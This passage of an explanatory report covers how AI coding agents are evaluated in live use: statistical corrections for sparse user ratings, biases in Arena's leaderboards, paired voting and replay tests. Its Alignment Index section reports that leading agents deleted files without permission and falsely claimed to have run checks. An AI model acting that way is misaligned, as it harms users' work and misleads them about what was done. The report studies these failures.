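| Progress (5) | Whether the session included a commit, push, pull, reset or rebase, which are operations in the version-control tool git |

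They trained three kinds of model to predict ratings from these features. On sessions held out from training, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.24 for logistic regression, 0.27 for gradient boosting and 0.29 for a random forest, the last two of which combine many decision trees. Giving the whole log to a language model and asking it to judge the user's satisfaction worked less well. Pushing code to a shared repository had a correlation of only 0.117 with ratings, so it accounts for about 1.4% of their variation.

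Chen and colleagues then ran four A/B tests. The table gives the change in satisfaction, with 95% intervals:

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |
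| Different memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives slightly different ones, 6–8% for the model changes and under 3% for the other changes.

The memory setting determines whether the agent condenses its history when it reaches 80 steps or 120. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers can use this setting to save money without making users less satisfied. But the interval includes differences of up to 13%, so the test was too imprecise to show that the setting doesn't matter.

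The features may help explain why GPT-5 got lower ratings. In rated sessions, users sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A code push occurred in 45% of GPT-5's sessions and 61% of Claude's. Chen and colleagues think users gave up on GPT-5 earlier. Yet GPT-5 misunderstood the user in 18% of sessions and left work incomplete in 35%, compared with 28% and 46% for Claude. Perhaps it had fewer chances to make mistakes because its sessions were shorter.

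Message counts are generally hard to interpret. The paper's text reports that users sent more messages when they could see the agent's plan, and treats this as a sign of engagement. But its feature table shows they sent fewer, 13.2 with the plan visible against 19.2 without it. Fewer messages could also be a good sign, if seeing the plan saved users from correcting the agent.

Chen and colleagues also compared ratings with seven benchmarks that test similar kinds of work. GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet on six of them, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher than Claude on the benchmark but 17.9% lower in ratings.

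Across the seven tasks, changes in benchmark results and in user ratings had a correlation of 0.66 between the two Claude models and −0.18 between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. The second figure is doubtful because the text gives −0.11, and recalculating it from the printed results gives about +0.30. Even if it were correct, a correlation of −0.18 from only seven tasks has a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to +0.7. Benchmark results and user ratings clearly conflicted on some tasks, but there is no good evidence that they generally change in opposite directions.

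### How predictions can stand in for ratings

PULSE uses prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The method combines a few human labels with many model predictions and gives valid confidence intervals without assuming the model is accurate.

Let $Y$ be the rating a user would give a session, and $f(X)$ the model's prediction from the session's features $X$. The average rating over all sessions splits into two parts:

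$$E[Y] = E[f(X)] + E[Y - f(X)]$$

The first part is the average prediction, which doesn't require any ratings. The second is the model's average error, which an evaluator can estimate from the rated sessions. With $n$ rated and $N$ unrated sessions, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

where the $\tilde X_j$ are the features of the unrated sessions.

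Suppose five users rated their sessions:

| Session | Rating | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.9 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.3 | −0.3 |

If the average prediction for the unrated sessions is 4.1, the estimate is 4.1 − 0.3, or 3.8 stars. This is lower than the average rating of 4.0 because the model predicts ratings 0.2 stars higher for the five rated sessions than for the unrated ones, and the estimate removes that difference on the assumption that it is due to luck. If every prediction were half a star higher, the average prediction would be 4.6 and the correction −0.8, so the estimate would still be 3.8.

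A poor model can add more noise than it removes, so PULSE multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right)$$

A weight of 0 gives the ordinary average rating, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier formula. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 3.9. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased, so evaluators can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance.

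Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out that weight and the resulting variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)} \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between ratings and predictions. Without predictions, the variance would be $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$. Predictions reduce this variance by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, however many unrated sessions there are. In a comparison of two agents, the variances of the two averages add, so the same limit applies if $\rho$ is similar for both.

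### Checking the reported gain

An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the best possible narrowing is $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Applying this formula to the published correlations gives limits that do not appear in the PULSE paper, and they are far below most of the gains it reports:

| Prediction model | Correlation | Maximum narrowing | Average reported | Largest reported |
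|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.7% | 19.0% | 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.3% | 39.5% | 65% |

The logistic regression results are close to the limit, and the small excess could be due to chance. The random forest predicts ratings only slightly better, yet its average gain is ten times larger. The headline figure of about 40% comes from the random forest.

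Chen and colleagues explain that the gain varies because the model predicts ratings better in some tests than in others. But narrowing an interval by 65% requires a correlation of about 0.94, and even the average narrowing of 39.5% requires about 0.80. A model with an overall correlation of 0.29 seems very unlikely to reach 0.94 in the planning test.

Gains in other work are also smaller. In *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on data from an experiment that gave people a monthly income. They kept 10% of the outcome data and used language-model predictions and other information about the participants to make up for the rest. Across fourteen outcomes, their best combination reduced the variance by 15.3% to 45.6%, which narrows intervals by about 8% to 26%.

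A correlation of 0.29 only slightly reduces the number of ratings needed. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 stars, roughly the reported benefit of showing the plan. Without predictions, this takes about 1,340 ratings per version, or 27,000 sessions at a 5% response rate. With predictions, it takes about 1,230 ratings per version, or 24,500 sessions.

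### Using the same ratings twice

The gains were most likely large because the random forest had been trained on the ratings it was predicting. Chen and colleagues report testing their models' accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, in which each model predicts only sessions left out of its training. They give the formula for the intervals but don't say whether the predictions for rated sessions also came from models that had not been trained on those sessions.

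This matters a lot for a random forest. Each tree trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the sessions, and a fully grown tree mostly memorizes the ratings in that sample. If the forest predicts a session from its own training data, about 63% of its trees return roughly the user's rating. The correlation between predictions and ratings could easily exceed 0.9, even though it is only 0.29 for new sessions. Logistic regression with 15 features can't memorize much, which would explain why its gains are realistic.

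Reuse explains the memory test less well, because the random forest narrowed the interval there by only 5.5%, close to the theoretical limit. Reuse could still explain the other tests if Chen and colleagues trained the forest without the sessions from the memory test, but it isn't clear from the paper whether they did.

Using the same ratings to train the model and to correct its predictions makes the interval too narrow and can also bias the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that reproduces every training label exactly. Its errors on the labeled data are all zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the average prediction, including any bias. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) used the same housing price data to train a model and to correct it, and their intervals missed the true value more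 often than they should have.

Cross-fitting avoids this without setting any ratings aside permanently. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version for situations where no trained model exists beforehand. For PULSE, it would work like this:

1. Divide the rated sessions into five groups, keeping each user's sessions together.
2. Train five models, each on four of the groups.
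3. Predict each rated session with the one model that didn't train on it. Predict each unrated session with all five models and average the results.
4. Calculate the estimate, the weight and the interval from these predictions.

The correction then uses only errors from sessions that, like the unrated ones, the model was not trained on. Training on half of the ratings and correcting with the other half is simpler, but each rating is then used for only one of the two steps. Zrnic and Candès found that cross-fitting consistently gave narrower intervals than splitting the data this way.

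If cross-fitting reduced the random forest's gain to about 4%, that would indicate that the larger gain came from reusing the same data. Chen and colleagues plan to release their code and the anonymized features, which should allow others to run this test. Until someone does, the intervals based on ratings alone are safer, and under those intervals only the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 is statistically significant.

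### When the response rate depends on the agent

Cross-fitting can't help if the users who rate differ from those who don't. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated sessions are like a random sample of all sessions, so that the model's average error is the same for rated and unrated sessions. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two groups on all 15 features. Only the number of messages differed by more than a small amount. A difference of 0.32 on their measure means that a random rated session would have more messages than a random unrated one about 66% of the time.

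This check is useful but limited, because two sessions with the same features can leave one user pleased and the other annoyed. If annoyed users were less likely to rate, the check might not detect it.

If users of two versions of an agent rate good sessions more often than bad ones, and to the same degree, both averages will be too high, but much of this bias will cancel out when the versions are compared. It is a bigger problem when a change to the agent also changes who rates. Users who give up on an agent may close the window without rating it, while users who stay and argue with it may want to record their frustration.

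Here are two invented agents with 10,000 sessions each. In both cases 80% of users would give five stars and the rest would give two. The only difference is that most of agent B's unhappy users leave without rating:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star sessions | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, rated | 400 | 400 |
| Two-star sessions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, rated | 100 | 40 |
| True average | 4.40 | 4.40 |
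| Average of the ratings received | 4.40 | 4.73 |

Agent B appears to be 0.33 stars (about 7%) better, roughly the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. The overall response rates, 5.0% and 4.4%, are so similar that a developer might not notice anything wrong. Collecting ten times as many sessions would narrow the interval but leave the same misleading difference.

A similar effect could have influenced the GPT-5 comparison, because GPT-5's rated sessions were shorter and longer sessions were more likely to be rated. GPT-5's true disadvantage was larger than reported if users who disliked it left early without rating it, but smaller if satisfied users finished quickly and left without rating it. Response rates by model and session length would help distinguish between these possibilities.

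### Correcting for missing ratings

The usual correction weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the user would give it. A rating from a group with a 5% response rate then represents 20 sessions, and one from a group with a 2% response rate represents 50. For agent B, the 400 good and 40 bad ratings would represent 8,000 and 2,000 sessions, and the average would again be 4.40.

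In practice, a developer doesn't know which unrated sessions were bad and has to estimate response rates from the logs. Suppose 1,000 of agent B's 2,000 bad sessions ended abruptly, and users rated 10 of them. The other 1,000 looked like ordinary sessions, and users rated 30. Weighting by whether the session ended abruptly lowers the average from 4.73 to 4.51, which removes about two-thirds of the bias. The rest remains because the other bad sessions look like good ones in the logs. Song and colleagues found the same limitation in their housing data, where every method they tried, including the plain average of the labels, was biased when the chance of having a label depended on the missing value itself.

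The correction can also be unreliable. In this example, ten ratings represent 1,000 sessions, so one unusual user can change the estimate a lot. If nobody rates a certain kind of session, weighting cannot correct for the missing ratings.

Developers can avoid assumptions about the missing ratings by calculating the worst and best cases. With 4.85% of sessions rated at an average of 4.07, the overall average would be 1.15 if every other user had given one star and 4.95 if they had all given five. That range is too wide to be useful. It is more practical to calculate how much the unrated sessions would have to differ from the rated ones to change which agent scores higher. If two agents' average ratings differ by 0.3 stars, the higher-rated agent is sure to stay ahead if each agent's unrated sessions would have averaged within about 0.16 stars of its rated ones, but few developers could be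 confident of that.

A better solution is to choose some sessions at random and work harder to get ratings for them, for example by paying users or contacting them again. Showing the usual prompt to a random subset wouldn't be enough, because about 95% of those users would still ignore it. But if 80% of a random subset responded with an average of 4.07, the overall average would be 3.46 at worst and 4.26 at best, before allowing for sampling error. Developers could still use the remaining sessions through prediction-powered inference. Payment might make some users more generous, so developers should offer the same amount for every version and make clear that it doesn't depend on the rating.

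The chance of selection can vary between sessions. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) presents a method that learns which cases to label. An evaluator might select sessions more often when the model is unsure about them, then weight the ratings to correct for the unequal chances. But every session needs some chance of selection. The restaurant dialogue system that skipped most callers whose verdict it could predict confidently doesn't meet this condition.

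### Learning from code that survives

Developers of coding agents can also look at what happened to the code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two such outcomes to train a critic, a model that scores an agent's work. One was whether the project accepted the pull request containing the agent's work. The other was code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remained in the final accepted version.

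These outcomes are nearly as rare as ratings. Of 151,837 work segments on OpenHands, 6% had a pull-request outcome and 4% had a survival figure. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore had the language model o3 label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, without seeing the outcomes. They then trained a small model to predict the features of every segment, and the outcome where they had one.

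The best critic reached an AUC of 0.69 for code survival. AUC is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critics trained only on benchmark-style tasks scored 0.45 to 0.48 on the real outcomes. The features didn't always help. Adding them lowered the AUC for pull requests from 0.64 to 0.58, and two other ways of using them to predict survival gave only 0.51 and 0.54. Because the 0.69 is the best of several attempts, it may be slightly too high.

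A critic like this can be quite useful for choosing between several attempts at a task. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on 148 programming problems that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Choosing the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight solved 73.8% of the problems, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Accepting the first attempt that scored above a threshold did about as well and took 1.35 attempts on average.

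The critic would help much less with estimating an average over all tasks than with choosing between attempts at the same task. If its scores are roughly normally distributed among both successes and failures, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 with the outcome. Prediction-powered inference could then narrow the average's confidence interval by at most about 6%. Scores can help with choosing as long as better attempts tend to score higher, but they make an average much more precise only if they explain much of the variation in outcomes.

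Missing outcomes cause the same kind of bias as missing ratings. A segment has a survival figure only if its code reached a commit that Wang, Chen and colleagues could trace back to it. If a user read the agent's code, disliked it and closed the window, that failure has no survival figure. An agent that drove more users away before they committed anything could therefore have a higher average survival rate.

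## Comparing agents in live use by random assignment and paired votes

The OpenHands A/B tests each compared two versions of an agent, while public leaderboards compare dozens of agents at once. Some leaderboards assign a random agent to each session and record the outcome, and others show people two agents' work on the same task and ask which is better. With either method, no agent should get easier tasks on average, but nothing ensures that users give feedback equally often about every agent.

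### One random model per session

In June 2026, Arena, a company known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, opened a leaderboard called Agent Arena. People bring their own work to an agent on Arena's website, and Arena randomly assigns each session an orchestrator, the language model that decides which tools to call. Arena also plans to randomize other parts of the agent, such as its tools. It doesn't tell users which model they have, even after they give feedback, so the developer's reputation can't sway them.

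In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. About 26% of the tasks were writing and debugging code, and about 11% were research.

For each model, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go than with a baseline mix of models. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of session $i$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $T_i$ be the model it got. The chance that session $i$ gets model $t$ is $p_i(t)$, and the model's share of the baseline mix is $q(t)$, which is usually the same for every model. Each session gets the weight $w_i = q(T_i)/p_i(T_i)$, and the estimated effect of model $t$ is

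$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The first fraction is the average outcome with model $t$, and the second is the average over all sessions. The weights prevent models that Arena assigns often from dominating the second average. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model | Chance of assignment | Sessions | Successes | Weight | Effect in points |
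|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 350 (70%) | 2/3 | +10 |
| B | 25% | 250 | 150 (60%) | 4/3 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 250 | 125 (50%) | 4/3 | −10 |

The plain average over all sessions is 62.5%, because half the sessions used the best model. The weighted average is 60%, and the effects are measured relative to this baseline.

A model's effect also depends on its competitors. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate joined, the baseline would rise to 65% and model A's effect would fall from +10 to +5, although A hadn't changed. In June, Arena gave GPT-5.5 at its high setting an effect of +10.7% on a chart of 18 models. On the August leaderboard of 49 models, Arena (2026) gave it +7.7%, but that drop alone is not evidence that GPT-5.5 got worse.

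Arena gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking reflects current models and tasks, but this makes the estimates less precise. The June article doesn't give the rate at which a session's weight falls. If the weight halved every week, even years of data would give estimates only about as precise as those from three weeks of equally weighted sessions.

Recency weighting reduces a bias that affects new models. A model added on Monday has worked only on this week's tasks, while the baseline also includes older ones. If tasks are getting harder, or experienced users are becoming more demanding, the new model will look worse than it is. Comparing models only on days when all of them were available would avoid this bias.

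### Five signals, then four

Arena estimated these effects separately for five outcomes, which it calls signals, and averaged the results:

| Original signal | What Arena measured | Where it can be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Tasks where the user clicked |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints in the user's messages | Tasks where the user commented on the work |
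| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction | Tasks with a correction |
| Bash recovery | How many more shell commands the agent needed after causing an error | Tasks where the agent caused such an error |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | All tasks |

Arena updated the method on November 18, 2026, and now lists four equally weighted signals: task completion (previously called confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. The list no longer includes tool hallucination, although it was the only one of the previous five signals that could be measured in every task.

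Arena's help page defines bash reliability in two ways. One counts a command as a failure if the agent caused the error, and the other counts the retries the agent needs after an error. Suppose one agent makes a single mistake in 100 commands but needs five retries to fix it, while another makes ten mistakes in 100 commands and fixes each on the first retry. The first agent is more reliable by the first definition but less reliable by the second.

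### What random assignment doesn't protect

Random assignment makes the users of different models comparable at the start of a session. The comparison stays fair for anything Arena can measure in every session, such as cost. But Arena measures steerability only in sessions where the user corrected the agent, and the model influences which sessions those are.

In this invented example, two models each get 1,000 comparable sessions with at most one mistake per session, and users correct every mistake:

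| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mistakes | 200 | 0 |
| Simple mistakes fixed | 180 | 0 |
| Hard mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Hard mistakes fixed | 30 | 40 |
| Steerability | 70% | 40% |
| Sessions that end with an unfixed mistake | 9% | 6% |

Model B makes fewer mistakes than model A and is better at fixing the hard ones. Its steerability is still 30 points lower, because A's score includes fixes to simple mistakes that B never makes. Counting the sessions that end with an unfixed mistake would put B ahead, but someone would also have to find the mistakes that users didn't correct.

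Approval clicks, like star ratings on the OpenHands platform, may miss unhappy users who leave without responding. Speed could also affect who clicks. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median task takes an hour with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and about nine minutes with Claude Opus 5.5 at its high setting. Users who come back after the longer wait may be more or less inclined to click.

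Arena could measure this bias by having people judge a random sample of sessions, whether or not the user had clicked. At 20 minutes per session and the CerealBar workers' average pay, judging 200 sessions for each of the 69 models in the Coding Index would cost about $100,000. Experts who can review code cost more, but a company of Arena's size could probably afford several times that amount.

Praise and complaints depend on how Arena classifies messages. In its June article, Arena gives "looks great" and "this is broken" as examples but doesn't explain who or what sorts the messages, or how often the sorting is wrong. Given the number of messages, a language model presumably does it. Its errors would bias the ranking if they were more common for some agents than others, for instance because one agent's users write longer and more mixed comments.

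It is also unclear how Arena counts tasks in which the user types neither praise nor a complaint. Suppose praise outnumbers complaints in 20 of 100 tasks, complaints outnumber praise in 10, and the other 70 have neither. The success rate is 20% if Arena counts those 70 as failures and 67% if it leaves them out. Such tasks are probably common, as they were in the study of people planning trips and meals with chatbots.

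Arena's help page says the system may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and leave a session unusable. Suppose this happens in 5% of a model's sessions and the replacement succeeds in 80% of those. Crediting these successes to the original model would raise its success rate by four percentage points, and dropping the sessions would exclude its worst failures from the results. Counting every switch as a failure of the original model would avoid both problems.

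### What the average hides

The Coding Index of November 22, 2026 covers more than a million sessions. It uses a points scale instead of percentages, and shows how much the choice of signals matters:

| Model, at its maximum setting | Overall index | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 |
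| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only four on task completion, where Sonnet 5.5 ranks first. If the index is a simple average of the four signal scores, Fable averages about 1,537 on the other three signals (praise, responses to corrections and shell commands) and Opus about 1,395, so almost all of Fable's lead comes from those three.

GPT-6.2 Astra is 34 points ahead of its Astra predecessor overall but 21 points behind it on task completion. Some of this may be chance, but a developer deciding whether to upgrade would reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they used.

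Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence. If models differ by 40 points on shell commands and by 10 on task completion, shell commands will largely determine the ranking. Three of the four signals reflect how pleased the user was, so the score partly counts user satisfaction three times. None of the four directly tests whether the finished work is correct.

The index also leaves out price. The median coding task costs $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.60 with Opus 5.5, both at their maximum settings, so the higher-ranked agent may be a worse choice for users who care about price.

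### Looking for failures in the logs

Since users can't react to failures they don't notice, Arena also looks for some failures in the records of sessions. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. It covers three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
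- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't finished.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and falsely claimed to have run checks.

Evaluators can look for such failures in every session, so random assignment protects this comparison better than it protects the comparison of steerability. Some failures are also easy to verify. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test run, the claim is false. Unauthorized actions are harder to judge because users rarely spell out everything they permit. One user might expect an agent to delete old files when tidying a project, while another might strongly object.

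Accurate labels are especially important because serious failures are probably rare. Suppose a labeler catches 90% of failures but also flags 3% of good sessions. It would flag 4.7% of sessions from a model that fails 2% of the time, and 3.9% from a model that fails 1% of the time. The second model fails half as often, but its measured failure rate is only 18% lower. Chance also adds uncertainty. With about 3,300 sessions per model, a 2% failure rate has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point.

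Arena's help page defines the three failures but gives no error rates for the labels. At 20 minutes per session, people would need 30,000 hours to review all 90,000 sessions, so a language model almost certainly labels most of them. Arena's own research in September 2026 found that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, and a judge might similarly favor agents built on the same model. A convincing check would have people label a random sample of every model's sessions, including ones the judge hadn't flagged, without knowing which model had produced them.

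### Paired votes and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of Arena's other leaderboards use paired votes, in which a user sees two anonymous answers to the same request and picks the better one. A hard request or a harsh user affects both answers, so these effects largely cancel out.

To turn many such votes into a ranking, evaluators usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system $a$ a strength $s_a$ and assumes that

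$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. These strengths allow comparisons between systems that were never paired directly. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so A should win about 69% of the time.

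Real preferences don't always fit a single scale. Suppose A and C do meet and split their 100 votes evenly, perhaps because C is unusually good at the tasks in those votes. The best-fitting strengths then predict that A beats B only 53% of the time, although it won 60%, and beats C 57% of the time, although it won half. The fit is a compromise between these results, and the ranking can change with the mix of tasks and opponents.

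Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's analysis of chess tournaments, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later reinvented independently. They also note that it works only if chains of wins and losses connect every system to every other. An unbeaten system has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher one would always fit slightly better. Evaluators can keep the estimate finite by penalizing extreme strengths.

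Many leaderboards rescale the strengths so that a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead to winning about 64% of votes. Arena's Coding Index uses similar-looking points, but they come from single sessions instead of paired votes, so a 107-point lead there doesn't necessarily correspond to a similar share of votes.

Paired voting is awkward for agents because it doubles the computation and requires the user to review two pieces of work. Long sessions are particularly difficult, since a correction that helps one agent may not apply to the other's work. In Agent Mode, where some sessions run for hundreds of turns, users work with a single agent.

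Voters can also miss factual errors, so Arena added a check for them to its chatbot rankings in July 2026. Search agents estimate how likely each factual claim in two answers is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins an additional comparison. A combined Bradley–Terry model gives these comparisons a default weight of 25%. This helps with claims that a search can check, but it wouldn't reveal whether a new program works.

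### Two agents on the same task

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied paired voting to agents that operate a computer. Two anonymous agents carried out the same request on matching cloud computers, and people voted on the results. The requests included vague instructions and work across several applications. The 2,201 votes produced a ranking of 12 agents with striking reversals from their order on static benchmarks.

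With 12 agents there are 66 pairs, so each pair got about 33 votes on average. The 95% margin of error for the win rate in one pair is about 17 percentage points. Each agent took part in about 367 votes, so the margin for its overall win rate is only about five points. That is enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but agents close together in the ranking could easily swap places by chance.

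Votes were related to instruction execution accuracy but also reflected other qualities. Wang and colleagues found that overall correctness mainly determined which agent people preferred, but people also favored agents that interacted well with them or corrected their own mistakes, even when both agents completed about as much of the task. A developer who wants to know whether an agent carried out users' instructions should therefore ask that separately from which agent they liked better.

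CoArena has a similar design but spells out more of the procedure. Two systems start a user's task at the same time in identical virtual desktops. A judge then watches both recordings and sees both results without knowing which system produced which. The judge can choose one system, declare a tie, reject both or abstain. The option to reject both is useful because the better of two failures could otherwise look like a success. The judge doesn't have to be the person who submitted the task, so some judges may not know what that person wanted.

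Three judges assess a random share of the comparisons to measure agreement, just as three judges assessed some of the work in the CerealBar study. The system for choosing opponents gives every agent some chance of selection and favors those with few votes. It also prefers pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, since a vote between very unequal agents provides little information. Kovuru and Jannu present no results from actual use. All the numbers in their paper are derived, simulated or illustrative, so the paper provides evidence about a design but not about any agent.

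CoArena also turns failed runs into training environments for developers. Training in these environments could improve agents, but because the same kinds of tasks determine their rank, their scores might rise faster than their performance on other tasks.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared robot control systems through a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who all had the same type of robot. Evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, then ran two systems on the same task without knowing which was which. They made more than 600 such comparisons across seven systems. Evaluators could use whatever objects their laboratory had, because only the two runs being compared needed matching conditions. But people had to set up and reset every scene by hand, so this method can't approach the scale of a software leaderboard.

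### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Chatbot Arena, the paired-vote leaderboard from which Arena grew, let a few companies privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They also argued that proprietary models appeared in more votes than open ones, which gave their developers more training data.

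The critics had their own model in the ranking, an open model called Aya Expanse. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they explain that they began the study after it seemed to appear in too few votes. While discussing this with the organizers, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that it published results only for publicly available models. It also rejected the critics' estimate that training on Arena's data could improve performance by up to 112%. That figure came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, not from human votes.

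A public policy doesn't remove the advantage of testing many variants, but the part due to luck is small. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents. Each score has a standard error of about six points, and the highest will be about 13 points too high on average, which is like winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. If the chosen variant then gets 30,000 new votes, this overestimate shrinks to about one point.

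If the variants really differ, new votes don't remove the advantage of testing several, because the company can still release the one that Arena's voters like best. Voters get a model they prefer, but its higher rank may reflect an appealing style more than greater ability.

Arena's later work supports the critics' more general point about data. In October 2026, Arena reported training the image generator FLUX.2-dev using five million of its paired votes. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. This shows that a developer with enough of Arena's votes can use them to climb one of its rankings, but the result is for images rather than chatbot answers and doesn't confirm the 112% estimate.

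Arena also has commercial reasons to please the companies it ranks, and it measures its own product on its own leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue and that every major AI lab used the leaderboard. In October, Arena announced a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion. The same month, it released a new version of Max, a product that chooses a model for each request, and advertised Max's performance on Agent Arena.

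None of this is evidence that Arena has altered a ranking. Arena has published its ranking software for paired votes and a history of its leaderboards, which makes the older rankings easier to check. To check the agent rankings, outsiders would need the outcome of each session and the probability that each model would be assigned to it. Arena could publish those without revealing users' files, but checking the labels for praise or deceptive completion would require seeing at least some of the conversations.

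## Replays, simulated users and model judges as substitutes

Live comparisons are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat a session exactly because the same user will act differently the second time. Developers therefore do much of their testing with substitutes for people. Replaying recorded situations removes the live user but can keep the human judge. A simulated user is a language model that replaces the person giving instructions, and a model judge replaces the person who decides whether the agent succeeded. Developers often use both, which leaves no people in the evaluation.

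### Restarting from recorded situations

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team tested agents in a simulated house called the Playhouse, where one player gives instructions or asks questions and the other responds. Live evaluation took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or 183 hours. The results were also hard to interpret, because people gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents.

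The team therefore created the Standardised Test Suite, which works like this:

1. Researchers choose a recorded interaction between two humans. In one, a player tells the other to touch a particular candle with a pillow.
2. The software replays the recording up to a chosen point, such as the end of the instruction, and makes the agent repeat the human's actions.
3. The agent takes over and acts on its own for a fixed time.
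4. A person watches the result and marks the moment of success or failure.

When a model played whole CerealBar games from the beginning, early mistakes made later instructions impossible to carry out. Having every agent take over from the same state prevents this.

Each agent attempted each of the first suite's 160 scenarios ten times. Judging the results took at most about 70 seconds of human time per attempt, less than a sixth of what live evaluation took. On recordings with known answers, judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of almost 90%.

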